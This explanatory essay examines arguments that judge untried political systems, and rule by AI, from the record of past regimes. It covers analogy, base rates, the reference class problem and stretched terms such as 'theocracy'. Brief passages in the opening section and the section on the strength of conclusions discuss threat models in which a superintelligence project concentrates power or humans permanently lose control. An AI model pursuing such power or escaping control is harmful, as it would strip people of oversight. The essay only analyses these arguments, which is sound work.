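# Arguing from past regimes to untried political and AI systems

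## What does an argument from past regimes claim?

Someone who argues from past regimes judges an untried system of government by how earlier governments turned out. People have long argued this way about constitutions, revolutions and economic programmes, and some now do so about artificial intelligence. One common argument is that socialist states became dictatorships, so a new socialist proposal will end in dictatorship too. Another is that rule by a single unaccountable power has gone badly, so rule by an AI system would too.

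Written out in steps, the argument about socialism runs:

1. The Soviet Union, China, Cuba and other socialist states became dictatorships.
2. This proposal is socialist.
3. Therefore a country that carries it out will become a dictatorship.

On 21 November 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives adopted a resolution that makes a closely related argument. The preamble to *H. Con. Res. 58* states that socialism "necessitates" concentrated power, and that such power has ended in totalitarian rule and dictatorship "time and time again". It cites the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The House resolved to oppose socialist policies in the United States. Richman (2025) reported a vote of 285 to 98, with 86 Democrats joining all the Republicans.

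The argument about AI has the same shape:

1. Rulers whom nobody could check or remove have governed badly.
2. Nobody could check or remove an AI system that held supreme authority.
3. Therefore rule by such a system would go badly.

Published versions of the argument differ on who the ruler would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against racing to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It infers from the power Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have accumulated that an American superintelligence project could concentrate power to a similar degree in the people who control it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) is about a superintelligent system that itself has the authority to bind people, with no democratic process behind it. Evidence about human rulers applies more easily to the American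 project, because its rulers would still be human.

Neither conclusion follows from its two premises alone. Each argument also needs a general rule, such as "socialist states become dictatorships". Aristotle described this structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reproduces his example of a speaker arguing that Athens should not fight Thebes. The speaker recalls that the war against the Phocians harmed Thebes, infers that fighting neighbours is an evil, and applies this rule to Athens, which is a neighbour of Thebes. The step from the rule to Athens is valid, so the risk lies in the step from the Phocian war to the rule, just as it lies in the step from the Soviet Union to a rule about socialism.

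### One case, or a count of cases

People take that risky step in two ways, and the two need different evidence.

An analogical argument infers that a new case will share some further feature with one past case, or a few, because it already shares others. The *source case* is the past case from which the argument draws its lesson, and the *target* is the proposal or future system to which the speaker applies that lesson. When an American warns against socialism by pointing to Venezuela, the source case is Venezuela and the target is the United States under socialist policies. Psychologists use nearly the same terms. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) compare an electric circuit to a plumbing system, and they call the plumbing the source, or "base", and the circuit the target.

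To make such an argument well, a speaker needs detailed knowledge of the source case, true statements about what the target has in common with it, and some reason to think that the common features have to do with the outcome. The last of these is the hardest to supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry borrows a deliberately silly example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, and nobody would conclude that congruent lines do. The similarity is real and has no bearing on the conclusion. According to the same entry, nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for valid analogical inference, so counting up similarities will not settle whether Venezuela is a good guide to anywhere else. An analogical argument can also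 fail because the speaker has the source case wrong, or because the target has some feature that would block the outcome. (What makes a past case relevant is a large enough question to need its own treatment.)

In a reference-class argument, a forecaster estimates how likely an outcome is in a new case from how often it occurred in a group of past cases. That group is the *reference class*, such as all governments since 1917 that called themselves socialist. The *base rate* is the share of cases in the class that had the outcome. If 30 out of 40 such governments had become dictatorships (invented figures), the base rate would be 75 percent. The forecaster then argues that the new case belongs to the class, so its chance of the outcome is about 75 percent unless something more is known about it.

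This form of argument needs a rule for choosing cases that does not depend on their outcomes, and it fails if the count includes the terrible cases but leaves out the uneventful ones. It also fails if there are too few cases to estimate reliably how often the outcome occurs, or if the untried system does not belong to the same class. The estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster groups together, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

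The preamble of the U.S. House of Representatives contains no base rate, even though its phrase "time and time again" sounds statistical. The legislators listed governments that ended in famine or mass murder but didn't give the total number of governments from which those cases came. Their list is a series of analogies that all support the same conclusion. It may still be good evidence, but it can't be used to calculate a percentage.

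People have tried to build reference classes for political questions. In McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, the management scholar Dan Lovallo recalls that Colonel Kalev Sepp put together 53 cases in 72 hours at the low point of the Iraq War, to help rethink where the conflict was heading. Lovallo credits the exercise with "temporary success", a modest claim that is hard to check. There is better evidence for reference classes in business. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer studied private-equity investment decisions and found that forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. But investors can look back on many finished deals and express each return as one number. There have been far fewer socialist states than company buyouts, and people disagree about how to score them.

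### The inside view and the outside view

The case for counting goes back to research on planning. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. Kahneman writes in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he asked each member to write down how long the textbook would take. The answers clustered around two years, including that of Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert. Kahneman then asked Fox how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated the present team as slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

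Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two ways of answering. An *inside view* is a forecast from the details and causes of the particular case, such as the team's guess of two years based on the chapters it had already written. An *outside view* is a forecast from the base rate of a reference class, without the details of the case, such as seven to ten years with a 40 percent chance of failure. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the outcome a fluke that should not count as evidence for the method. He instead defends the method on the general ground that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

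*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the American military's research agency, stated the idea earlier. It distinguished an "internal" approach from an "external" one and explained why the internal approach makes plans look too good. A building is finished on time only if there is no strike, late delivery, freak weather or other mishap. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. With ten independent mishaps at 5 percent each, for instance, it is about 40 percent. A planner who examines them one by one will tend to miss this. The external approach starts from how long such buildings usually take, which already includes the delays mishaps cause.

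They did not want forecasters to throw the details away. Their procedure starts with the class average and moves from it toward the forecaster's own estimate, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and results. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its kind average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 percent of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If ρ is zero, the publisher should predict the average.

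Taking the inside view of a political proposal would mean examining who commands the police, whether courts can overrule the planners, and how voters could remove the government. Taking the outside view would mean examining what became of governments of that type. The formula suggests that confidence in the new safeguards should move a forecast away from the record only as far as such confidence has proved right before. Nobody has measured ρ for constitutional design, so the formula gives the direction in which to adjust a forecast but not the amount. Kahneman and Tversky presented their procedures as suggestions that had not been systematically evaluated. They also accepted that some questions, such as when leukaemia will be cured, have little or no usable record, and that an expert must then work from the details alone.

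### Possible, likely, unavoidable

Arguments from past regimes also differ in the strength of their conclusions, and speakers often shift from one strength to another. The Congressional Record's *Denouncing the Horrors of Socialism* (2025) contains the floor debate on the House resolution. Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, who introduced the measure, closed her speech by warning that what happened to the Venezuelans "could happen to the Americans", which claims that the outcome is possible. The phrase "time and time again", in the preamble, suggests that it is likely. "Necessitates" implies that something is unavoidable, but the legislators applied that word to the concentration of power and used only the looser phrase for the dictatorship that follows.

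One past case can support the claim that something is possible. If Venezuela was a strong democracy with great oil wealth, as Salazar described it, and became a dictatorship under a socialist government, then those things can occur together. Someone who thinks the United States is immune has to say what protects it. This conclusion is modest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists among its common-sense guidelines that a weaker conclusion makes an analogy more plausible. The entry also separates arguments that try to show a hypothesis is worth taking seriously from arguments that try to give it a probability. But Germany in 1933 shows that a democracy with a largely private economy can become a dictatorship too, so possibility alone gives no reason to prefer one economic system to the other.

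A speaker needs to know what share of socialist governments became dictatorships to show that dictatorship is likely under socialism. Showing that socialism makes dictatorship *more* likely also requires the share among comparable governments that were not socialist. One case can't establish either claim, because an outcome with a 5 percent chance still happens now and then.

Calling dictatorship unavoidable is a different sort of claim, because it means that no member of the class, tried or untried, could escape it. A single exception would refute the claim, while even an unbroken record of confirming cases would not establish it. If the true chance of dictatorship were 80 percent, ten independent cases would still all end that way about one time in nine. The claim could be supported by a mechanism, meaning a chain of causes from the feature to the outcome, together with a reason why nothing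 in the target could interrupt it.

The AI argument has the same gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent loss of human control. A case for either would have to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *The Manhattan Trap* uses the comparison with Xi and Putin to claim that a superintelligence project *could* concentrate power to an extreme degree. A few lines later, it makes the stronger claim that liberal democracy is *unlikely* to survive even an American victory in the race. The comparison cannot support this second claim, which depends on the paper's further reasoning about the scale of the new power and the unaccountable process that a race would produce. That is inside-view reasoning and needs to be judged as such.

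### Two opposite errors

People can also go wrong by ignoring a record that applies. Salazar told the House that Venezuelans used to make fun of Cubans and thought the same thing could never happen to them, because they had oil and a strong democracy and weren't trapped on an island. She is a politician recalling this in support of her own resolution, but research describes a similar pattern. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Tversky thought that detailed knowledge of a case and intense involvement in it make this neglect worse. People who draft political programmes or build AI systems usually have both.

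Opponents of the resolution accused its supporters of the opposite error, applying a record that does not fit. In the Congressional Record, Representative Maxine Waters called it absurd to suggest that decades-old programmes such as Social Security and Medicare were leading America toward Stalin's Russia. Representative Jim Himes ironically offered Denmark and Finland as socialist countries that had "exhibited horrors". His argument depends on counting those countries as socialist, which many people would deny, but it does challenge a resolution against socialism "in all its forms".

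Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made fun of the same error in a dialogue, *The Outside View’s Domain*. His Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life and death must generate each other too. The other speaker, Phaecrinon, objects that life and death are different things. Plato replies that research shows the outside view predicts better, and that people point out differences only to dodge a generalisation they dislike. Phaecrinon is right to object. But the Venezuelans in Salazar's story made the same objection about Cuba. Their country really was different, yet by her account its oil and strong democracy did not prevent the outcome.

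## Why does the estimate depend on which cases are grouped together?

Before it became a dictatorship, Venezuela was a major oil exporter, a long-standing democracy, and a Latin American country whose government called itself socialist. A forecaster could have put it in any of those groups, and the share of countries that became dictatorships may well differ between them. Studying Venezuela more closely would not have settled which group to use. Two people can therefore count correctly from the same history and get different base rates, which is known as the reference class problem.

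The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. In one example, an imaginary man named John Smith wants to know his chance of living another year. Venn supposes that 98 in 100 men aged thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 people with cancer. Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer, so all three figures apply to him. Venn thought people rarely notice that they are choosing between such figures, because they usually put a thing under one heading out of habit or because of its name. Introducing someone as "a cancer patient" already assigns him to a class, as does introducing a proposal as "socialist".

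Choosing between two classes is a fairly mild problem when one contains the other, as the class of men contains Englishmen. Members of the narrower class resemble Smith more closely, but there are fewer of them. Venn advised stopping when narrowing the class further would lose more than it gained.

Choosing a group is much harder when a case belongs to two groups that only partly overlap. Suppose living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An English patient with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, and both statistics could be true whether nearly all such patients died there or nearly all recovered. Venn admitted that in practice he would use the tuberculosis figure, because a patient's lungs matter more to his health than his birthplace does. But he pointed out that this reason comes from knowledge about causes, which neither statistic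 contains.

### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that every probability, even of a single event, refers to a frequency in some class. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of a 1938 book, he gave the example of a die with a 5/6 chance of landing on a number above 1. One throw can't confirm or refute that figure, because a 1 is possible if the chance is 5/6 and a 4 is possible even if it is only 1/6. Only a long run of throws can test it. When a doctor says that a tuberculosis patient will probably die, the probability is likewise the frequency of death among similar patients. Reichenbach applied the same reasoning to history, arguing that Napoleon's illness at the battle of Leipzig is probable because the chronicles that report it are of a type that has usually proved reliable.

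The estimate then depends on which cases count as "similar". Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for a life insurer, who can go from men of fifty to men of fifty who smoke and still have thousands of records, but it works badly when records are few. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, imagine an insurer who wants to compare a customer, Alice, only with people identical to her in every way, and finds none. The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed stopping instead at a class that nobody could divide further in a way that changed the rate. Roth and Tolbert note that nobody can confirm from a finite set of records that a class meets this standard, because the standard covers every possible division.

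For political systems, the records run out quickly. Suppose 40 past regimes share a label, and 29 of them became repressive.

| Class | Regimes | Became repressive | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All regimes with the label | 40 | 29 | 72.5% |
| One-party states | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Multi-party states | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Multi-party states with worker-owned firms | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose someone now proposes a multi-party state with worker-owned firms under the same label. An opponent can cite 72.5 percent, a cautious supporter 20 percent and an enthusiast zero. All three can count correctly and still get different figures because each groups the proposal with a different set of past cases.

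Reichenbach's advice rules out the estimate of zero, since two cases are too few for reliable statistics. If the true rate for such regimes were 72.5 percent, there would still be about an 8 percent chance that both escaped repression. If it were 20 percent, the chance would be 64 percent. The two cases are therefore some evidence against the higher rate, but they don't rule it out. The advice is less clear about the ten multi-party states, because ten is also a small number. One more repressive regime among them would have raised the rate to 30 percent.

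The full set of 40 is larger, but its rate depends on the mix of regimes in it. If there had been 30 multi-party states and 10 one-party states, with the same rates in each group, only 15 of the 40 would have become repressive, or 37.5 percent. Venn pointed out that the rate for a mixed class holds for new members only if they arrive in the same proportions as before. The proposal is for a multi-party state, which seems a good reason to prefer 20 percent. But an opponent could reply that repressive governments often ban rival parties, so a historian who recorded each party system late in a regime's life would have counted some failed multi-party states as one-party states. The 20 percent would then be too low.

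### Partial pooling

Statisticians often avoid choosing between a small class and a large one by combining them. One simple method, a form of *partial pooling*, adds some imaginary cases to the small class and assumes that they turned out at the rate of a wider class:

estimate = (k + m × w) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of real cases in the small class, k is how many of them had the outcome, m is the number of imaginary cases, and w is the rate in the wider class. The result lies between the small class's rate, k/n, and w, and it moves toward k/n as the number of real cases grows. Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting a forecast toward the class average has the same form.

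Neither of the two regimes with worker-owned firms was repressive, so n is 2 and k is 0. Suppose m, the number of imaginary cases, is 5. If the wider class is the ten multi-party states, the imaginary cases add 5 × 0.2 = 1 repressive regime, and the estimate is 1/7, or 14 percent. If the wider class is all 40 regimes, the imaginary cases add 5 × 0.725 = 3.625, and the estimate is 3.625/7, or 52 percent.

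In this example, the choice of wider class affects the estimate more than the small class's record does. Suppose the two repressive multi-party states had been the two with worker-owned firms. The rate in the small class would then be 100 percent instead of zero, while the wider rates stayed the same. Pooling the small class with the multi-party states would give an estimate of (2 + 1)/7, or 43 percent. That is lower than the 52 percent we got by pooling a small class with no repressive states with all 40 regimes.

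The estimates also depend on the number of imaginary cases. With one instead of five, the two estimates for the record with no repression are 7 and 24 percent, and with twenty they are 18 and 66 percent. A researcher with dozens of small classes could estimate a sensible number from how much those classes differ from one another, but this is impossible with a single class of two regimes. With 50 real cases, no repression in any of them, and five imaginary cases, the estimates would be about 2 and 7 percent, and few people would argue over the difference. Weighting each past regime by its similarity to the proposal would avoid a sharp boundary between classes, but somebody would still have to decide which similarities count.

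### Classes that cross

The classes in the example are nested, but most real proposals also belong to classes that only partly overlap, such as federations, poor countries, and states founded after a war. Reichenbach thought that when nobody has statistics for the overlap between two such classes, no inference is possible until someone collects them. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster can often draw an inference without those statistics.

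In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. Sixty percent of residents with south-facing flats own cars, as do 40 percent of residents on the third floor, and nobody knows the rate for residents who are in both groups. Thorn forms every pair of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeps only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself always passes this test, so the set of pairs counts as a narrower reference class to which he belongs. If the two known rates are a and b, the share of these pairs that own cars is:

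ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

For Robert this gives 0.24/0.48, or 50 percent, and it would give the same result for Venn's English patient in Madeira. That seems a reasonable answer when the evidence on each side is equally strong.

Thorn's formula looks much less reasonable once a wider rate is known. Suppose 90 percent of all regimes in a collection became repressive, but only 60 percent of those with independent courts and 60 percent of those with a free press did. Each feature goes with less repression, so most people would expect a regime with both to be safer than a regime with only one. Because the formula leaves out the 90 percent rate, it gives 0.36/0.52, or 69 percent, which is higher than the rate for either feature alone.

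Devanesan (2023) sides with Reichenbach in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, using a medical example. A doctor may know what each of two drugs does when taken alone, but together their effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan argues that without evidence about how the drugs interact, there is no rational estimate for a patient who takes both. This seems right for most political cases. Thorn's pairs consist mainly of two different residents and contain no information about how two features behave in the same person or the same state. If courts protect people only where newspapers report what the courts decide, the rate for each feature separately will be a poor guide to states that have both.

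Forecasters sometimes have information that the percentages leave out. Roth and Tolbert retell a puzzle about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid to enter. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he counts as an attendee, 10 percent as a Scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. The puzzle is meant to have no answer, but the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so at least one person who paid was both a Scout and a Canadian. Historians of regimes can also look up which states belong to more than one group, since they have a list of them, but they usually find two at most.

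### Is the problem only about counting?

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines a probability as a frequency in a class.

The classical account of probability, associated with the French mathematician Laplace, divides the number of favourable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones. Someone who lists the outcomes for a new state as "democracy" and "dictatorship" gets a probability of one half for dictatorship. Splitting dictatorship into "military dictatorship" and "party dictatorship" raises that to two thirds. The estimate therefore depends on how future outcomes are grouped, as well as past cases. Reichenbach objected that Laplace's followers had to assume which outcomes were equally possible before seeing any evidence.

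On the logical account, which the economist John Maynard Keynes defended, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a statement. "This state is socialist" may support a forecast of dictatorship to a different degree than "this state is socialist and has competing parties" does. The propensity account treats a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. Someone must then decide whether the set-up includes only the constitution or also the army, neighbouring states and the price of oil.

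The choice of group can still arise on the subjectivist account, which seems the best way to avoid it because it treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. In its most permissive form, the account requires only that someone's beliefs be consistent with one another. Devanesan observes that a person could then believe there is a 99 percent chance that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided they gave a 1 percent chance that it won't. Subjectivists who want to rule this out usually say that beliefs should match known frequencies where there are any. But a patient may be a smoker, a diabetic and an athlete, with a different frequency of heart attacks in each group, so the believer has to choose among them just as the statistician did.

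Hájek accepted that some versions of these accounts avoid the problem. He called them "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probability guide their beliefs or actions.

Hájek's own proposal is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. On his view, "the probability that this state becomes repressive" is incomplete, just as "the distance to Caracas" is incomplete until someone says from where. The probability can be 72.5 percent given the label and 20 percent given the label and competing parties, and neither figure is a mistaken estimate of a single true probability.

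That settles part of the dispute, since the opponent and the supporter are not contradicting each other when they quote those two rates. Hájek conceded that a practical problem remains, because someone voting on the proposal still needs to know which conditional probability to act on. Nobody has a frequency for cases that match the proposal in every known respect, a point Devanesan makes about patients, so the voter can't solve the problem by conditioning on everything known.

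People still form decent estimates from mixed evidence, and Devanesan points out that we could not safely leave the house otherwise. They do it by knowing something about causes. Roth and Tolbert describe a failure to use such knowledge at a Washington club where most of the attendants were Black and few of the members were. A white woman took the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin did not. She had grouped people by race when she could have told almost certainly from his clothes that he was not an attendant. States that will become repressive have no such obvious marker, so people who agree on the counts of past cases can reasonably disagree about which features matter. They disagree in the same way over whether to group advanced AI with earlier technologies, with weapons or with nothing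 at all.

### Many predictions, or one

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is smaller for anyone who makes many predictions of the same kind. Their main example is a hospital that uses a statistical model to predict which patients will be readmitted. The model in effect assigns each patient to a reference class. Two models might match the records equally well on every group that anyone has thought to check and still disagree about many patients. The hospital would then seem to have no good reason to prefer either model.

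When two models disagree about patients' risk of readmission, a hospital can treat the patients they disagree about as a new reference class. It puts the patients for whom the first model's figure is much higher in one group and those for whom the second model's figure is much higher in another. It then checks what happened to the patients in the larger group. Suppose the models predicted average readmission rates of 30 and 10 percent for this group. Whatever the true rate is, at least one of them is wrong by ten points or more. The hospital corrects any model that is far off and repeats the process. Each correction lowers that model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must stop. By then the two models disagree substantially about only a few patients.

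Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes about 34,000 records, ignoring constant factors, for two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of cases. That is a modest amount of data by the standards of medicine or insurance. They say explicitly that the method does not help with a single prediction about one individual.

Proposals for a new kind of government are mostly single cases. A country adopts a constitution once, under conditions that nobody can recreate, and the result may take decades to appear. In the invented example, the opponent who says 72.5 percent and the supporter who says 20 percent disagree about multi-party states with worker-owned firms. To use the hospital's method, they would need to check many such states, but there are only two. Political scientists who forecast coups for every country every year are closer to the hospital's position,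 but they study familiar types of government.

A long list of regimes may contain less information than its length suggests. The guarantee for the hospital assumes that each record is an independent draw from the same population. After 1945 the Soviet Union helped bring communist governments to power in Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria, so those countries are hardly three independent trials of an economic system.

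People can also change which group they are counted in once they know the record. Venn noticed that once his English patients saw the insurer's tables for Madeira, they would all apply as tuberculosis sufferers to pay the lower premium, which would change the make-up of both groups and make the tables wrong. Similarly, a party that knows how badly governments called "socialist" are thought to have done can choose another name, and the regimes that keep the old one will then be a different mix from those that used it before.

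## How can one word, such as "theocracy", cover governments that behave differently?

People commonly call both Vatican City and Iran theocracies, because clergy govern Vatican City and clergy took power in Iran in 1979. Vatican City has fewer than a thousand residents, most of whom live there because they work for the Catholic Church. Iran has about 90 million, most of them natives with no other country to go to. A count of past theocracies would include each as one case.

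"Theocracy" is an *umbrella term*, a word people apply to many systems whose differences may affect the outcome. "Socialism" and "autocracy" are others. Every general word leaves out some differences, but this becomes a problem when someone learns what a few theocracies did and expects the same of the rest.

### Covering more cases by saying less

The world had about 80 states in 1946 and was approaching 150 by 1970. Political scientists described the new states with words that earlier scholars had developed for Western ones. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, complained that they made the words fit by making them vaguer.

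Sartori used two terms from logic. The *extension* of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the set of properties a thing must have for the word to apply. Normally one grows only if the other shrinks. "Civil service" applies only where there is a modern state. "Administration" applies more widely, and "staff" more widely still, because every ruler has helpers of some kind. Sartori called such a series a ladder of abstraction. A researcher who moves up it covers more cases but can say less about each.

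A ladder of increasingly general terms for religious government might run from "rule by a pope" through "rule by clergy" to "rule by a small minority". Whatever is true of all small ruling minorities is also true of popes. But popes usually take office in their sixties or seventies, and we can't infer anything from that about other clergy who govern. Aristotle's example also moves up a ladder, from the Phocian war to a general rule.

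*Conceptual stretching* means applying a word to cases that lack its defining attributes. Listeners still expect those attributes because the speaker has not openly given up any of the word's meaning. Sartori borrowed an example from the sociologist Reinhard Bendix. "Village" commonly implies some minimum of cohesion among the inhabitants, and Bendix noted that settlements in India lacked it. Someone who calls such a settlement a village, and infers that its people will act together, is relying on cohesion they lack. A commentator makes the same mistake by calling a government a theocracy because its president prays in public, and then warning that priests will soon overrule the courts.

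One way to detect stretching is to ask what the word excludes. In the "group theory of politics", popular in the 1950s, everything in political life counted as a group, and Sartori objected that nobody ever said what was not a group. If a word excludes nothing, no observation could show that it doesn't fit.

### Members that share no attribute

In *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, Collier and Mahon (1993) pointed out that the members of some useful categories don't all share the same defining attributes, although Sartori had assumed that members of a category always do. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had compared such categories to a family whose members look alike even though there is no single trait they all share.

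Collier and Mahon give a hypothetical example of six cases and six attributes, in which each case lacks a different attribute. Any two cases share four attributes, so the resemblance is strong, but no attribute belongs to all six. A researcher who starts from one case and drops each attribute that a new case lacks will have none left by the sixth, and may throw away a good category. Their real example is labour relations in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico. Scholars reasonably described all four as "corporative" for decades, although the four states organised, subsidised and controlled labour groups in different ways.

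Generalisations about such a category are less reliable than they look. Suppose the six cases are regimes and the third attribute alone causes repression. Five of the six will be repressive, and a forecaster who knows only the label will give a seventh member an 83 percent chance of repression. Someone who checks whether the seventh regime has the third attribute can predict far more accurately. If repression needs the second and third attributes together, only four of the six will be repressive, and the label predicts repression even less well. The base rate is correct in both cases, but it mixes regimes that have the cause with regimes that lack it.

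Collier and Mahon also describe *radial* categories, which have a central type and variants that each share some part of it. The linguist George Lakoff's example is "mother". The central type is a woman who supplies half of a child's genes, gives birth to the child, brings it up and is married to the father. A birth mother may only have given birth to the child, and a stepmother may only be married to the father. Both resemble the central type more than they resemble each other.

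"Democracy" works in a similar way, they argue. Its central type combines broad political participation, limits on state power and, on some accounts, relative economic equality. Adding an adjective to such a word can widen it. "Electoral democracy" covers countries that hold competitive elections but lack much else people expect of a democracy, so it includes more countries than "democracy" in the full sense. The adjective in "bureaucratic authoritarianism" instead picks out a smaller group within authoritarian regimes. A reader who assumes that "electoral" also narrows the group will expect electoral democracies to have protections that many of them lack.

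Theocracy fits the radial pattern fairly well. In the central type, clergy rule by religious law and claim to act for God. Iran after 1979 has all these features. Saudi Arabia enforces religious law, but a royal family rules it. We would learn little about Saudi princes by studying how Iranian clerics promote and discipline one another, though that might help us understand another state that clergy run. Collier and Mahon wanted to keep categories like this. They asked researchers to explain why the attributes belong together and accepted that researchers can settle whether a given government fits only by knowing the cases in detail.

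### Which governments are theocracies?

The Jewish historian Josephus coined the word "theocracy" in *Against Apion*, near the end of the first century. Other peoples, he wrote, had entrusted power to one man, to a few or to the many, whereas Moses had placed all authority in the hands of God. People still had to judge lawsuits, though, and Josephus described priests managing public affairs under a high priest. Later writers have used the word for rule by clergy, rule by religious law and rule in God's name, and each meaning covers a different set of states.

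Megoran (2009), in *Theocracy*, defends the first meaning, under which very few governments are theocracies. Iran and Vatican City qualify, and on most views so does Afghanistan under the Taliban. Saudi Arabia does not, and neither does the United Kingdom, although an archbishop crowns its monarch and some bishops sit in Parliament. Bhutan's highest Buddhist official has traditionally been the king's most important adviser, but Bhutan is a monarchy, so it does not qualify either.

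If theocracy means rule by religious law, the term also covers Saudi Arabia. It still covers Iran, Afghanistan and Vatican City, whose legal system rests on the law of the Church. A religious test for office is not enough to make a government a theocracy. *Theocracies as Political Systems* (Potz, 2019) notes that Algeria's constitution requires a Muslim president, but that requirement does not put clergy in charge or make religious law supreme.

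Of the three meanings, "rule in God's name" covers the most governments. It fits most of the kings of medieval Europe and arguably still fits the British monarch, since the coins say that he reigns by the grace of God. This meaning is the closest to Josephus's, but people whom it fits may reject the word. Hizb ut-Tahrir, an Islamist party founded in 1953, wants a single state under a caliph for all lands with a Muslim majority. It denies that this would be a theocracy, because the people would elect the caliph and sovereignty would belong to God and not to the clergy. That denial is reasonable under the first meaning, but a state in which sovereignty belongs to God is a theocracy in Josephus's sense.

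Some writers go further and apply the word wherever religion influences politics. Megoran reports that several called the United States a theocracy under George W. Bush because of his faith and Christian leaders' access to the White House. Others speak of "secular theocracies", meaning Western governments that campaign against racism or sexism with what these critics see as Protestant zeal. In 1896 Friedrich Ratzel, the founder of modern political geography, declared that all ancient states were theocracies. Megoran objects that it would be hard to find any society without some religious influence on its politics. The word would then exclude nothing, which was Sartori's complaint about "group". Megoran adds that clerics who hold state power govern very differently from monarchs or democrats with religious beliefs, and that a broad definition makes this difference harder to see.

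### Four cases compared

Even the shorter lists contain very different governments. The table compares four that people often call theocracies: Iran under its constitution as amended in 1989, Vatican City, Tibet before China took control in the 1950s, and Geneva from 1541 to 1564, when the Protestant reformer John Calvin was its leading pastor.

| | Who rules | How rulers gain office | Can subjects leave? | Who interprets the law |
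| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | A senior cleric, the Supreme Leader, above an elected president and parliament | An assembly of clerics picks the Leader; voters elect the assembly from approved candidates | Mostly, though the state bars some critics from travelling | Clerical judges, and a Guardian Council that can veto laws |
| Vatican City | The Pope, with full legislative, executive and judicial power | Cardinals elect him for life | Yes, and citizenship normally ends with the job | The Pope, and courts that act in his name |
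| Tibet | The Dalai Lama or a regent, with monks and lay nobles sharing the offices | Monks look for a child whom they recognise as the last Dalai Lama reborn | Many peasants owed labour to an estate and needed permission to go | Monastic and lay officials |
| Calvin's Geneva | Councils of laymen | Male citizens elect the chief magistrates every year; the councils choose most of their own members | Yes, and the councils banished some opponents | The councils for civil law, the pastors for scripture |

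Calvin's Geneva was not a theocracy if the word means rule by clergy. Calvin held no civil office, and he became a citizen of the middle rank only in 1559. Yet Geneva's lay council burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy in 1553, and Calvin supported a death sentence. Vatican City, which is ruled by clergy, has executed nobody since it was founded in 1929. A study of whether theocracies kill heretics would therefore include Vatican City and miss Servetus's execution if it counted only clerical governments.

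Vatican City's record is probably mild largely because it has no ordinary subjects. A resident who objects to papal rule can walk into Italy. Until the nineteenth century, the popes also ruled a large part of central Italy, whose inhabitants were mostly peasants and townspeople, and that government executed criminals and rebels. It had much the same kind of ruler, chosen in much the same way, but it governed far more people and in a very different century.

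### Is the word worth keeping?

An essay published by E-International Relations argues that scholars should drop "theocracy" altogether. It calls the word a stereotype that Western analysts adopted after the Iranian revolution and then applied to every movement for religious law in the Muslim world. Islam strongly influences politics in Saudi Arabia, Iran and Indonesia, but the essay describes the first as an absolute monarchy, the second as a clerical oligarchy and the third as a democracy. It adds that in popular argument "theocracy" has become a term of abuse that atheists use against religious conservatives.

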